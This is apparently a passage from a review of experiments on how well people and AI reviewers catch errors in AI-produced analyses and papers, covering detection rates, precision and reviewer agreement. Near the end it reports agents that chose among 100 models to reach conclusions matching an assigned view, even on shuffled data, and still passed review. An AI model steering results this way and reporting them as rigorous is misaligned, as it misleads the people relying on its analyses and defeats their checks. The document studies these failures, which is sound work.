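Too much trust can't fully explain why reviewers miss errors, because Virk and Liu warned their participants repeatedly and paid the best performers extra, and the participants still missed serious flaws. The study had no unwarned group, so we can't tell how much the warnings helped. Ma and colleagues measured trust before the task and found no clear relationship with the quality of the notebooks, though 20 people are too few to rule one out. *To Believe or Not To Believe* comes closest to supporting trust as a cause, since people given AI explanations trusted the system too much and missed more errors. But the experiment varied the type of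 aid rather than trust itself, so the explanations might have lowered detection either by raising trust or by drawing attention away from the source.

Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs that teams had relied too heavily on ChatGPT. In the earlier version of the paper, teams that sent ChatGPT fewer messages found more errors, which is consistent with overreliance. In the published version, teams that sent fewer messages found fewer errors, though the difference could be due to chance. The number of messages is also a poor measure of reliance, since a team that keeps questioning the answers may send many messages.

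None of these experiments varied the time available, so the effect of time is mostly guesswork. Virk and Liu's participants who spent longer on a task were not noticeably better at judging the alternatives. Reviewers still missed most of the known errors in the published papers after seven hours. A deadline may cause problems before review begins, by forcing people to choose between finishing an analysis and understanding it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the participants who could best explain their models had completed an average of 30% of the required notebook, compared with 76% for the others. One senior data scientist handed the whole task to three agents, did not look at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before he could review the result.

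Hidden steps are the only candidate on this list that researchers have deliberately changed in a data analysis task. When Virk and Liu separated the steps, more readers noticed the single price. But making the steps visible is not enough, since the teams without AI in the trial could read every line of code and still missed about 78% of the known errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests a different remedy by comparing researchers who search a paper and its code alone with researchers who have help from an AI audit agent.

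Expertise probably helps, but less than one might hope. Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts based on their self-rated experience and skills. When later questioned about the model they had built, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Only two people recognised the circular label, and both were experts. Yet four of the six experts who built a model had the leak in it, compared with seven of the nine novices. That difference is far too small to mean anything in a group of this size. Three experts scored zero on understanding, and the experts who scored low had left most of the work to the agent.

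These comparisons are also only correlations. Experts knew more than novices, but they also more often broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's choices. Researchers can't assign expertise at random, but they could train a randomly chosen half of a group to look for leakage and then give everyone the same flawed notebook.

Random assignment in the trial isolated the effect of having ChatGPT available but did not show why the effect occurred. Teams may have believed its answers, lost time writing prompts, or read less of the code themselves. In later discussions, members of AI-assisted teams said they had delegated small jobs such as finding files and kept control of the ideas. They already knew the results by then, so Brodeur and colleagues treat these accounts as possible explanations, not as independent evidence.

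The type of error seems to matter at least as much as the type of reviewer. People often caught a questionable choice when the text stated it openly, but they did much worse when they had to notice that something was missing or check a sentence against a number. Many silent errors are of this kind. In the shop example, a report could accurately describe the join and the sum behind the 900, and every step would sound reasonable. A manager who reads it more carefully may be no more likely to object. A row count would expose the error, but a reviewer has to know to ask for one. The participants in these studies received general instructions to look for mistakes, so it is unclear how much better they would have done with a short list of specific checks, such as a row count.

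## Experiments on automated reviewers

Anyone can have a language model run a list of specific checks on a finished report for very little money. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best reviewer was a language model that cost $0.30 a paper. But the share of known errors found by the best reviewer ranges from 21% in one experiment to 99% in another. Part of this difference is due to improvements in automated reviewers, since the lowest rate comes from early 2025 and the highest from July 2026. The rest comes from differences in the errors, the instructions and the rules for counting an error as found.

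### Benchmarks from 2025

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on SPOT, a benchmark of 83 recent papers with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The models received the text and images of each paper and had to list every error with its location. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors, but only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched errors in the benchmark.

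o3's results varied greatly with the type of error. In four attempts it found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which made up 27 of the 91 errors. Only 22 errors resemble mistakes in data analysis: 18 were values that didn't match between text, tables and figures, and four were misused statistics. Son and colleagues also left out errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. Most bad joins would belong to that group.

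*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used planted errors instead. Language models rewrote passages in machine learning papers so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held, which produced 713 papers with one planted error each. The reviewing model returned a ranked list of suspicious passages and succeeded if one of them contained the error. GPT-5, the best of the five models, found 39.1% of the errors when its top ten passages counted and 19.2% when only its top three did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest, found 19.8% with ten passages, so the number of passages counted mattered about as much as the choice between the best and the worst model.

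### From 30% to 99% on policy evaluations

The highest rate comes from economics. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a University of Zurich project that used AI to generate 1,000 papers between January and April 2026, each about the effects of a policy such as a tax or a subsidy. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so the two economists measured how well automated reviewers could do it.

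The researchers first had to decide what counts as an error. Suppose a paper states that its data came from the U.S. Census Bureau, that it used a particular kind of regression, and that it found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these statements is either true or false, and a reliable reviewer should report the false ones. The researchers' codebook, CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), sorts the errors such a paper can contain. It is at version 0.92, and they expect to keep revising it, as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases. They don't claim that it covers every possible error.

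The benchmark measures what share of these errors a reviewer finds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 configurations on papers with a single error. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price at which a reviewer could find half the errors fell roughly 90-fold within a year.

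An agent's analysis can easily contain more than one error, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that detection gets worse when a paper contains several. Their abstract does not give the size of the drop. They have tested 18 configurations on papers with two errors, but these don't yet include every new model. Even if detection did not get worse, a reviewer with a 99% chance of finding each error would find all ten errors in a paper only 90% of the time. If its chance of finding each error were five in six, it would find all ten only 16% of the time.

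The precision result comes from an expert's judgment of the findings of Codex 5.5, which had the highest detection rate when the economists chose a model for that check. The 99% result comes from a different model, for which there is no precision figure.

A manager also cannot use the reviewers' own confidence scores to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a person. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the scores too poorly calibrated for this. A well-calibrated reviewer would be right 90% of the time when it reported 90% confidence.

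The abstract and introduction don't state whether the reviewers received the code and data or only the text. This affects which errors the 99% could cover. In the census example, a reviewer who had only the text couldn't tell whether anybody downloaded the data.

A separate experiment on scientific code makes such a high rate more believable. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system in which one model reviews AI-written code changes. The researchers planted defects such as confusing degrees with radians or shifting histogram bins by half their width. GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably the same model as in Codex 5.6 Sol, rejected 46 of the 47 defects that reached the reviewer, while the weakest model rejected 31. But GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected the most changes that contained no planted defect.

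### One model in three other tests

GPT-5.5 was the best single model in three other experiments from 2026, so the tests can be compared using the same model. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and applied statistics. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 60.5% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 63.9% in machine learning papers. In Litvak's experiment, it found 66 of 100 errors, or 71 with more reasoning.

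These results are close, given that different people planted different errors in different fields. A reasonable estimate is that this model, given simple instructions, finds 60% to 70% of the errors that a careful reader could find in the text.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested OpenAIReview, a system that divides a paper into passages and checks them one at a time. For each passage, the model sees the neighbouring text and a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims so far. It then updates the summary and moves on, and a final step merges duplicate comments. This lets the model notice, for example, that a symbol no longer has the meaning it had several sections earlier. GPT-5.5 found more errors of some types than of others when it worked this way:

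| Type of planted error | GPT-5.5 with one prompt | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local change to a formula or number | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All errors | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The summary helped with errors that a reader can recognise only by remembering an earlier part of the paper. It barely helped with a wrong sign or a changed number, which the model could already have judged from the surrounding lines. These local changes matter for data analysis because many silent errors end up as a single wrong number.

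Some of the local changes may not have been errors. Nguyen and colleagues read a sample of 40 planted errors and judged that 33 were valid, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. The doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and altered empirical claims, so the true detection rate for wrong numbers is probably a little higher than 47.3%.

Litvak's reviewers had the most trouble with missing information. In one paper he deleted the statements on pre-registration (a public record of the planned analysis) and the assurance that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried several analyses and published the one that worked, but none of the systems' reviews raised this question. Litvak points to AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models were bad at identifying what was missing from a document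 even when they also had the original. His reviewers had only the shortened version. An agent's report has the same kind of gap if it doesn't mention how many rows an inner join dropped.

### Pooling several reviewers

If one reviewer misses an error, another may catch it. In Litvak's experiment, the best language model caught 71 errors, and nine language model configurations together caught 91. Adding two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, raised the total to 93. Litvak concludes that the models' misses are only partly correlated.

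His results make it possible to test how strong the correlation is. If all the models had missed the same errors, pooling would have added nothing to the best model's 71. If each model's misses had been independent of the others', the share of errors that escaped them all would have been the product of their miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 ≈ 0.0005

If the models' misses were independent, all of the models would miss the same error only once in 2,000 errors. They all missed nine in 100 because their misses overlap heavily. Pooling their findings still caught 20 of the 29 errors that the best model had missed.

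Some of the overlap is expected, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each appear twice, with and without extra reasoning. Counting only the better version of each leaves seven models. If their misses were independent, all seven would miss the same error only about once in 300 errors, far less than the 9% that the nine configurations together missed. Even the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, just three reviewers, would together have missed only 6.7% if their misses were independent, slightly less than the nine configurations did.

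Models can miss the same errors even if they don't share habits, because some errors are hard for every reader to catch. All the language models missed the same nine errors, and seven of those were the omissions that nobody caught. Only two of the other 93 errors were missed by all the models, though we would expect practically none if their misses were independent. Adding more models of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help much with omissions, but it can help considerably with other errors.

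Pooling had a similar effect in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Six models in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the planted errors, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5 alone. All six missed the other 16.7%, though they would have missed only about 0.7% if their misses had been independent. Some of these misses may be harmless changes that the models were right to ignore, because the score counts every unflagged change as a miss and seven of the 40 planted changes that Nguyen and colleagues inspected were doubtful as errors.

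Pooled reviews are also long. Litvak's nine language model configurations wrote 3,211 comments on ten papers, or about 320 per paper including duplicates, and someone has to find the real errors among them.

Running the same model several times is a cheaper alternative, but the evidence on it is mixed. Litvak ran each language model three times and found no additional errors, though he notes that he could have varied the setting that controls randomness. In Son and colleagues' test, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one attempt and 37.8% in four, whereas four independent attempts would have found about 56%. The two results may differ because a model with a low detection rate has more left to find on a second try. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* did not include repeated runs, so it cannot settle this. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that, on general-purpose code, both repeating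 a review and combining models from different families raised detection. Repeating a review produced a roughly constant number of false alarms per additional error found, and combining models produced more.

### How much the instructions matter

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested the effect of asking a reviewer to check specific things. He planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference and left evidence against each error in the paper. For example, an abstract might give a program's speedup as 2.5 times while the results section still gave 2.25. The reviewers were two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large.

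When Alharbi asked the models for an ordinary review, they found 12.1% of the errors. Telling them to compare the abstract's numbers with the tables, and statements about figures with the figures, raised this to 22.2%. This instruction is easy to add, so there is little reason to leave it out. But even with it, the models missed 78% of errors that they could have found by comparing two parts of the paper.

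A lack of instructions explained only part of the models' problems. They found fewer errors when they received the figures along with the text. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never seen, so a manager can't assume that a reviewer who comments on a chart in detail has looked at the chart.

Instructions can make an even larger difference with newer models. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions on checking a paper's mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. The table gives the share of planted errors found. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, used Claude Opus 4.7 as its model.

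| Reviewer | Astrophysics: one sentence | Astrophysics: 978 lines | Machine learning: one sentence | Machine learning: 978 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks almost useless with the short request, but it finds up to half of the errors with the long instructions. A low score on an open-ended review is therefore weak evidence of what a model could find if told what to check. The ranking of the models also depends on the instructions. In astrophysics, Claude Code is far behind GPT-5.5 with the short request but matches it with the long one.

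Claude Code's results also help explain why instructions matter, because having tools improved its reviews only when the instructions led it to use them. With the short request in astrophysics, it read each paper and replied without writing any scripts, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 91.1% of the numerical errors.

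Even with detailed instructions, Claude Code never fetched the papers that an author cited, although it could have. Skepthical, a reviewing system built by the same researchers, has a separate module that must read the cited papers. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7%. In machine learning the advantage disappeared, probably because the models' training already covered that literature well. Skepthical also combines models from three developers, so the module may not explain all of its advantage in astrophysics.

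Longer instructions are not always better. With a concise version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors in astrophysics, more than with either the single sentence or the 978 lines. In machine learning, it found 76.1% with the concise version, more than with the single sentence but less than with the 978 lines. The content of the instructions probably matters more than their length, and the best version may depend on the field.

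### Why the rates differ

The best result from each main experiment shows how many things change at once:

| Experiment | Best single reviewer or system | Known errors per paper | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | o3 | usually one | 21.1% |
| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5, ten guesses | one | 39.1% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | Skepthical | four | 70.6% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | ten | 71% |
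| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | several | 71.6% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | GPT-5.5, long instructions | four | 81.1% |
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Codex 5.6 Sol | one | 99% |

Newer models clearly detect more errors. CRED provides the best evidence, because the detection rate rose from about 30% to 99% within a single benchmark. Comparing o3's 21.1% with Codex 5.6 Sol's 99% would exaggerate the progress, because o3 had to find real errors in ten scientific fields, many of them in images.

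However, newer models can't account for the whole difference. In February 2026, the best models found about 83% of the errors in CRED. The models that Litvak ran in March 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, found at most 60% of the errors in his test. At least 20 percentage points of this gap must therefore come from something other than the date. Litvak's deliberate use of omissions is one likely cause, and the number of errors per paper may be another.

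A paper with ten errors might be harder to review completely because the reviewer stops after finding a few serious ones. The CRED results broadly support this. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested a related effect and found that the severity of a paper's other errors made no measurable difference to whether a reviewer found a given one. But every altered paper in that experiment had four errors, except one that had three, so the researchers couldn't compare them with papers that had only one. Having only one error in a paper doesn't guarantee a high detection rate either, as GPT-5's 39.1% shows. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests a checker for published AI papers, uses 90 planted mistakes in 15 altered papers, or six per paper, so its detection rate also comes from papers with far more known errors than those in the main CRED test.

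The mix of errors matters too, as GPT-5.5's uneven results in OpenAIReview show. The codebook determines this mix because it lists the kinds of errors that researchers can plant or count. Litvak drew his errors evenly from 62 categories in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to conclusions that apply a result too widely, while CRED covers policy evaluations. A reviewer that finds 99% of the errors in one codebook might find far fewer in another, particularly if the second includes errors that nobody thought to include in the first. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* makes the same point about its own audits of scientific code, where the detection rate changed even with what the task described as the product to be checked.

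Reviewer3 and 'coarse, two systems that Nguyen and colleagues tested, return only their five to ten most important comments, which limits how many errors they can find. Reviewer3 found 26.5% of the planted errors, less than half of what GPT-5.5 found with one prompt. Its short list may still suit an author who wants to know the worst problems first. More comments don't always mean more errors found, though. In Litvak's experiment, GPT-5.5 caught 66 errors with 704 comments when it ran without extra reasoning, and 71 errors with 512 comments when it ran with extra reasoning.

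The researchers used different rules for matching a comment to a known error. Xi and colleagues counted a passage as correct if it contained the error. Son and colleagues also required a description of the same error. Nguyen and colleagues required the comment to quote the altered text and explain what was wrong with it. Under this rule, a reviewer who noticed that the abstract and a table disagreed, but quoted only the table, would get no credit if the researchers had altered the abstract.

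Requiring reviewers to give the right reason usually lowers their detection rate by a few points. In the astrophysics pipeline, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 46 of 47 defective changes (98%), but only 44 (94%) for the planted defect. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a model flagged 23 of 25 fabricated results and gave a sound reason for 21. These differences are small compared with the gap between 39% and 99%, so this requirement is unlikely to explain much of that gap. The limit on guesses probably explains more, since it halved GPT-5's rate.

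Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who asked several AI systems to check four published papers in economic theory, each containing an error he had helped to identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes constructed a counterexample or a corrected proof, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers is a very small sample, and errors in proofs are unlike errors in data. Still, these errors had survived peer review, whereas language models often write the planted ones, which may be easy for other language models to spot. Nguyen and colleagues warn of this bias in their own benchmark.

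### Errors like those in data analysis

Litvak, Nguyen and colleagues, Alharbi and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* all tested reviewers on papers without giving them the analysis code or the data. The reviewers could therefore catch an error only if it left some trace in the paper, such as two numbers that disagree, a conclusion that doesn't follow or a missing explanation. A bad join may leave no such trace. In the shop example, a reviewer could catch the error by comparing parts of the report if the orders were given as 900 in the summary and 600 in a table, but not if they were given as 900 throughout.

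*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested an automatic check that traced each number to its source. The check flagged every inconsistency between a report, its results file and its log, but it couldn't detect a result that was wrong in all three. A language model did much better on these cases, catching the 23 of 25 fabricated results mentioned above. Because the test used fabricated results, it doesn't show that a model would do equally well with an honest mistake, such as a faulty join.

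The experiments cover statistical errors best. Nguyen and colleagues' category of experimental errors includes misinterpreted results and p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result). GPT-5.5's 85.2% is therefore encouraging, though the category also includes reversed cause and effect, which is more an error of interpretation than of calculation. One of Litvak's errors removes a statistical transformation required for a meta-analysis (a combined analysis of earlier studies). Alharbi's errors include a result described as significant with a p-value of 0.08. When asked for an ordinary review of the text, Pixtral-Large found 67% of such errors and Qwen2.5-VL found 28%. Another of Alharbi's alterations makes a paper openly state that its authors trained and tested a model on the same data, which is a form of leakage, but an agent that leaks data by accident usually won't disclose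 it.

The astrophysics pipeline is the planted-error experiment that most closely matches errors in preparing data. Its planted errors, such as confusing degrees with radians or shifting the edges of a bin, let the code run and produce a believable number. Reviewers detected 66% to 98% of the errors, but they read the code changes, so these rates don't apply to a manager's assistant that sees only the final report.

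Joins and row selection are the least covered. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) provides some evidence on errors that nobody planted. Its system rebuilds the analyses of published finance papers (about 315, judging by the number of audit rounds), and several automated reviewers check the work. In the first round, the code reviewer found errors that made the estimates unreliable for 49 papers. The sample reviewer found gaps between the rebuilt data and the paper's own inclusion rules for 246 papers. Such gaps resemble the 184 eyes that an agent left out of the Moorfields analysis.

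These counts suggest that automated reviewers can find many selection errors when given the rules and the rebuilt sample, though the counts don't give a detection rate. At the end, 115 papers still had gaps, so finding a problem did not always lead to a repair.

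## False alarms and disagreement between reviewers

GPT-5.6 Sol caught nearly all the planted defects in the astrophysics code, but it also raised the most objections to changes without a planted defect. Its detection rate doesn't count those objections. A program that flagged 70% of analyses at random would catch 70% of the wrong ones, but the analyses it passed would be no more reliable than unreviewed ones.

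### What a pass or a flag is worth

Suppose a reviewer either passes or flags each analysis as a whole. Three rates then determine how much a manager can rely on the verdict:

- the error rate *p*, the share of analyses that are wrong
- the detection rate *r*, the share of wrong analyses that the reviewer flags
- the false alarm rate *f*, the share of sound analyses that the reviewer flags

Out of all analyses, a share *p*(1 − *r*) is wrong and passes, while (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) is sound and passes. Among the flagged ones, *pr* is wrong and (1 − *p*)*f* is sound. It follows that:

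- Share of passed analyses that are still wrong = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]
- Share of flags that are right (precision) = *pr* ÷ [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The table applies these formulas to 1,000 analyses, with a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The inputs are illustrative. In the benchmark studies of Grok 4.5 and DS-STAR, 16% and 41.8% of delivered answers were silently wrong, and an error rate of 28% lies between these figures. The detection rate is close to GPT-5.5's best results on papers. The false alarm rate is a guess, because few experiments give reviewers enough sound work to measure it.

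| | 28% of analyses wrong | 2% of analyses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and flagged | 196 | 14 |
| Wrong and passed | 84 | 6 |
| Sound and flagged | 72 | 98 |
| Sound and passed | 648 | 882 |
| Share of passed analyses still wrong | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Share of flags that are right | 73% | 12.5% |

When errors are common, most flags are correct, but about one in nine analyses that pass review is still wrong. When errors are rare, an analysis that passes is much less likely to be wrong, but seven out of eight flags are false alarms. The people following up those flags may stop taking them seriously before they find a real error.

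The best way to improve the reviewer depends on which verdict the manager relies on. With an error rate of 28%, raising the detection rate to 99% would cut the share of passed analyses that are wrong from 11.5% to 0.4%. With an error rate of 2%, the same improvement would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 12.5% to 17%. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.4% for half of the flags to be correct without a change in the detection rate.

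Pooling reviewers increases false alarms as well as detection. If three such reviewers make their mistakes independently and a flag from any one of them counts, together they catch 97% of the wrong analyses but also flag 27% of the sound ones. When 2% of all analyses are wrong, only 7% of the analyses they flag actually contain an error. Real reviewers miss many of the same errors, so the gain in detection would be smaller than this.

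The error rate can also change while a reviewer is in use. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on Proofs and Prompts, reports a search for counterexamples in mathematics papers posted online. The search found a major problem, meaning a central claim that needs reworking, in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026 but in only 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which could explain the drop, although 1.46% is only two papers. If these were the true error rates, the share of the reviewer's flags in the table that are correct would fall from 31% to 9%, even though the reviewer itself had not changed.

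### Measured precision

Few studies measure both detection and precision, and those that do often measure them on different material. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision for an older model than the one that found 99% of the errors.

*To Err Is Human*, from December 2025, measures both false alarms and missed mistakes for a checker built on GPT-5. The checker calls the model once to list objective mistakes in a machine learning paper, such as a wrong formula or a number that differs between text and table, and again to re-examine the list and remove false alarms. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. It also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted in copies of their own papers.

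The precision figure has two limitations. The study's own authors judged the flags, and they drew the 60 papers only from those in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious. Precision could be different in papers with only minor flags.

Even if the 83.2% figure holds everywhere, the checker would be useless for deciding which papers to pass, because it flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 of the 2,500 papers the researchers ran it on. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, so a manager would need to know which flags matter. The checker labels a mistake substantive if it could change a result or mislead a reader. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker labeled 76 substantive and the human judges labeled 86, but only 62 were labeled substantive by both. A manager who read only the flags the checker marked substantive would therefore miss 24 of the 86 mistakes that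 the judges considered substantive, as well as any the checker failed to find.

Some false alarms came from errors in reading the paper. One paper correctly gave a convergence rate of 1/√n, but the software that converted the pages to text dropped the square root, so the checker reported an error. In another, the checker misread the indentation of some pseudocode and attached an "else" to the wrong condition. The researchers found such cases fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanation, but a manager without the original document might not.

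Automatic repair can also introduce errors. For 240 confirmed mistakes, the checker proposed 207 corrections, of which 157 were right. These were 75.8% of the proposals but only 65% of the mistakes. An agent that applied every correction without asking would also change some statements that were already correct.

Precision can look excellent in a small informal test. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes checking a few dozen published mathematics papers with AI. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. One was in one of his own papers, where he had long wondered about a calculation. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem misdescribed some of the objects. The result is encouraging, but a reviewer with a true precision of only 55% would also get five right in a row about one time in 20. The test also doesn't show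 how many mistakes the AI missed.

### The 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced in a widely shared post on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026) replied, in *In defense of astrophysics*, that many of the errors were the AI's own. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the reported errors in papers he knew.

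The first item on the list concerned a 2015 paper that simulates how the chemical composition of galaxies depends on their mass. Claude objected that the simulations matched observations only if one mixed different calibrations, the formulas that turn a galaxy's light into an estimate of its composition. Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and so not an error, even though he had co-written one of the papers that criticise the claim. The proposed correction also relied heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each one has known uncertainties.

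The scale of the project was also easy to misread. According to the post, the project audited 50,000 papers, but most were only screened for problems such as retractions, copied text and traces of chatbot writing, and this screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 added later. That is 1.3 major errors per paper examined, a far more serious accusation than 872 errors in 50,000 papers.

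The dispute doesn't establish how many of the 872 flags are wrong. Durrett gives one side of it, and Torrey looked at only a few flags, chosen because he knew the papers. Specialists could estimate the share of correct flags to within about ten percentage points by judging 100 picked at random, but no one has done this yet.

### Opposite conclusions that pass review

Another specialist might disagree with Torrey's judgement that the galaxy paper was generous but not wrong. Such judgements are common in data analysis because a question often leaves open what to measure, which records to include and which model to fit.

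Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how far these choices can move a result. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 four questions on which researchers disagree: how immigration affects attitudes to the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, half of the agents received a prompt describing a scientist with one view, and the other half received a prompt describing a scientist with the opposing view. All the prompts required a rigorous analysis, and none specified a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

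The agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs. The "pro" agents tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and the "anti" agents tended to report that it lowers support. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views that had analysed the same survey. One analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Most of these analyses passed review. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of 160 after another agent had repaired faults in how they calculated uncertainty. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged each of 40 analyses without knowing that an AI had written them, and 31 got a pass from at least two of the three. The reviewers were told to fail an analysis only for an error so serious that nobody should trust the estimate, and not to count a different but defensible choice as a mistake.

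Neither pass rate shows that the analyses were free of silent errors. The reviewers saw a structured summary of each analysis, which listed the outcome, sample, controls and model. They did not see the code, so they could not have seen a bad join.

### How well the reviewers agreed

Counting how often two reviewers give the same verdict can be misleading. If both pass 90% of analyses by drawing lots, they will still agree on 82% of them, because both will pass 81% and both will fail 1%. Statisticians therefore correct for chance:

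(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In this example, with 90% passes, the best-known version, Cohen's kappa, would put chance agreement at 82%. When nearly everything passes, chance agreement is so high that kappa can be low even for reviewers who rarely disagree. Miao and colleagues therefore used Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of passes, giving 18% here. This formula assumes that reviewers guess only on difficult cases, and that such cases are few when one verdict dominates.

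AC1 is more lenient than kappa. The two reviewers who draw lots get a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78. By comparison, the average AC1 of 0.30 between the human reviewers is very weak. They passed 69% of analyses on average, so two reviewers agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the 57% expected from drawing lots at the same pass rate.

The AI review agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, with an AC1 of 0.52. Only one split of the verdicts fits these figures and the majority's 31 passes, assuming the standard formula:

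| | AI passed | AI failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority passed | 24 | 7 |
| Human majority failed | 5 | 4 |

Cohen's kappa for this table is 0.20, and unrelated verdicts at the same pass rates would agree on about 25 analyses. If the human majority was right every time, the AI caught 44% of the wrong analyses and flagged 23% of the correct ones, and 36% of its flags were right. Discarding the analyses it failed would have lowered the share of wrong analyses only from 22.5% to 17%. These rates are rough because the human majority failed only nine analyses and the AI's pass rate in the reconstructed table is lower than its 86% overall. More importantly, the three human reviewers barely agreed with each other, so their majority verdict is a poor standard of truth, and the AI may have been right in some of the 12 disagreements.

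The weak agreement also matters to a manager who has only one review. If one qualified person passes an analysis of this kind and another fails it, the difference may come more from the reviewers than from the analysis. A narrower question, such as whether a join changed the number of customers, leaves much less room for opinion.

### Selective choices

In one version of the immigration experiment, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. Opposing agents still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap 40% as large as on the real data. That gap must have come from the agents' choices. These analyses had also passed the AI review.

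An agent that fits 100 models to data with no real effect can expect about five to come out significant at the usual 0.05 level. If it reports only one of these, its summary may describe a reasonable sample, sensible controls and a standard model. Every statement in the summary can be true, but the result is misleading because the reader never sees the other 99 models.

The agents' records show that opposing agents got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and grew again when they chose which model to report. When two agents saw the same weak negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare, the "anti" agent took it as evidence, while the "pro" agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Both responses are defensible, but an agent that questions only unwelcome results will tend to reach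 a welcome one. A manager who mentions the answer they hope for could have a similar influence, though the prompts in the experiment stated much stronger views than most requests do.

Reviewers checking for errors can still narrow the options by rejecting indefensible models, but they can't tell whether an agent chose a sound model because of its result. Similar gaps remained even when Miao and colleagues fixed the measures of immigration and welfare support in advance, because the agents could still choose the sample, the controls and the type of model.

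They therefore propose comparing a reported result with the results that other acceptable analyses would have given. Their m-value is twice the share of those analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. If 15 of 1,000 alternatives are at least as negative as the reported result, the m-value is 0.03. The m-value resembles a p-value, but it measures how unusual a result is across different analyses of the same data rather than across different data that could have been observed.

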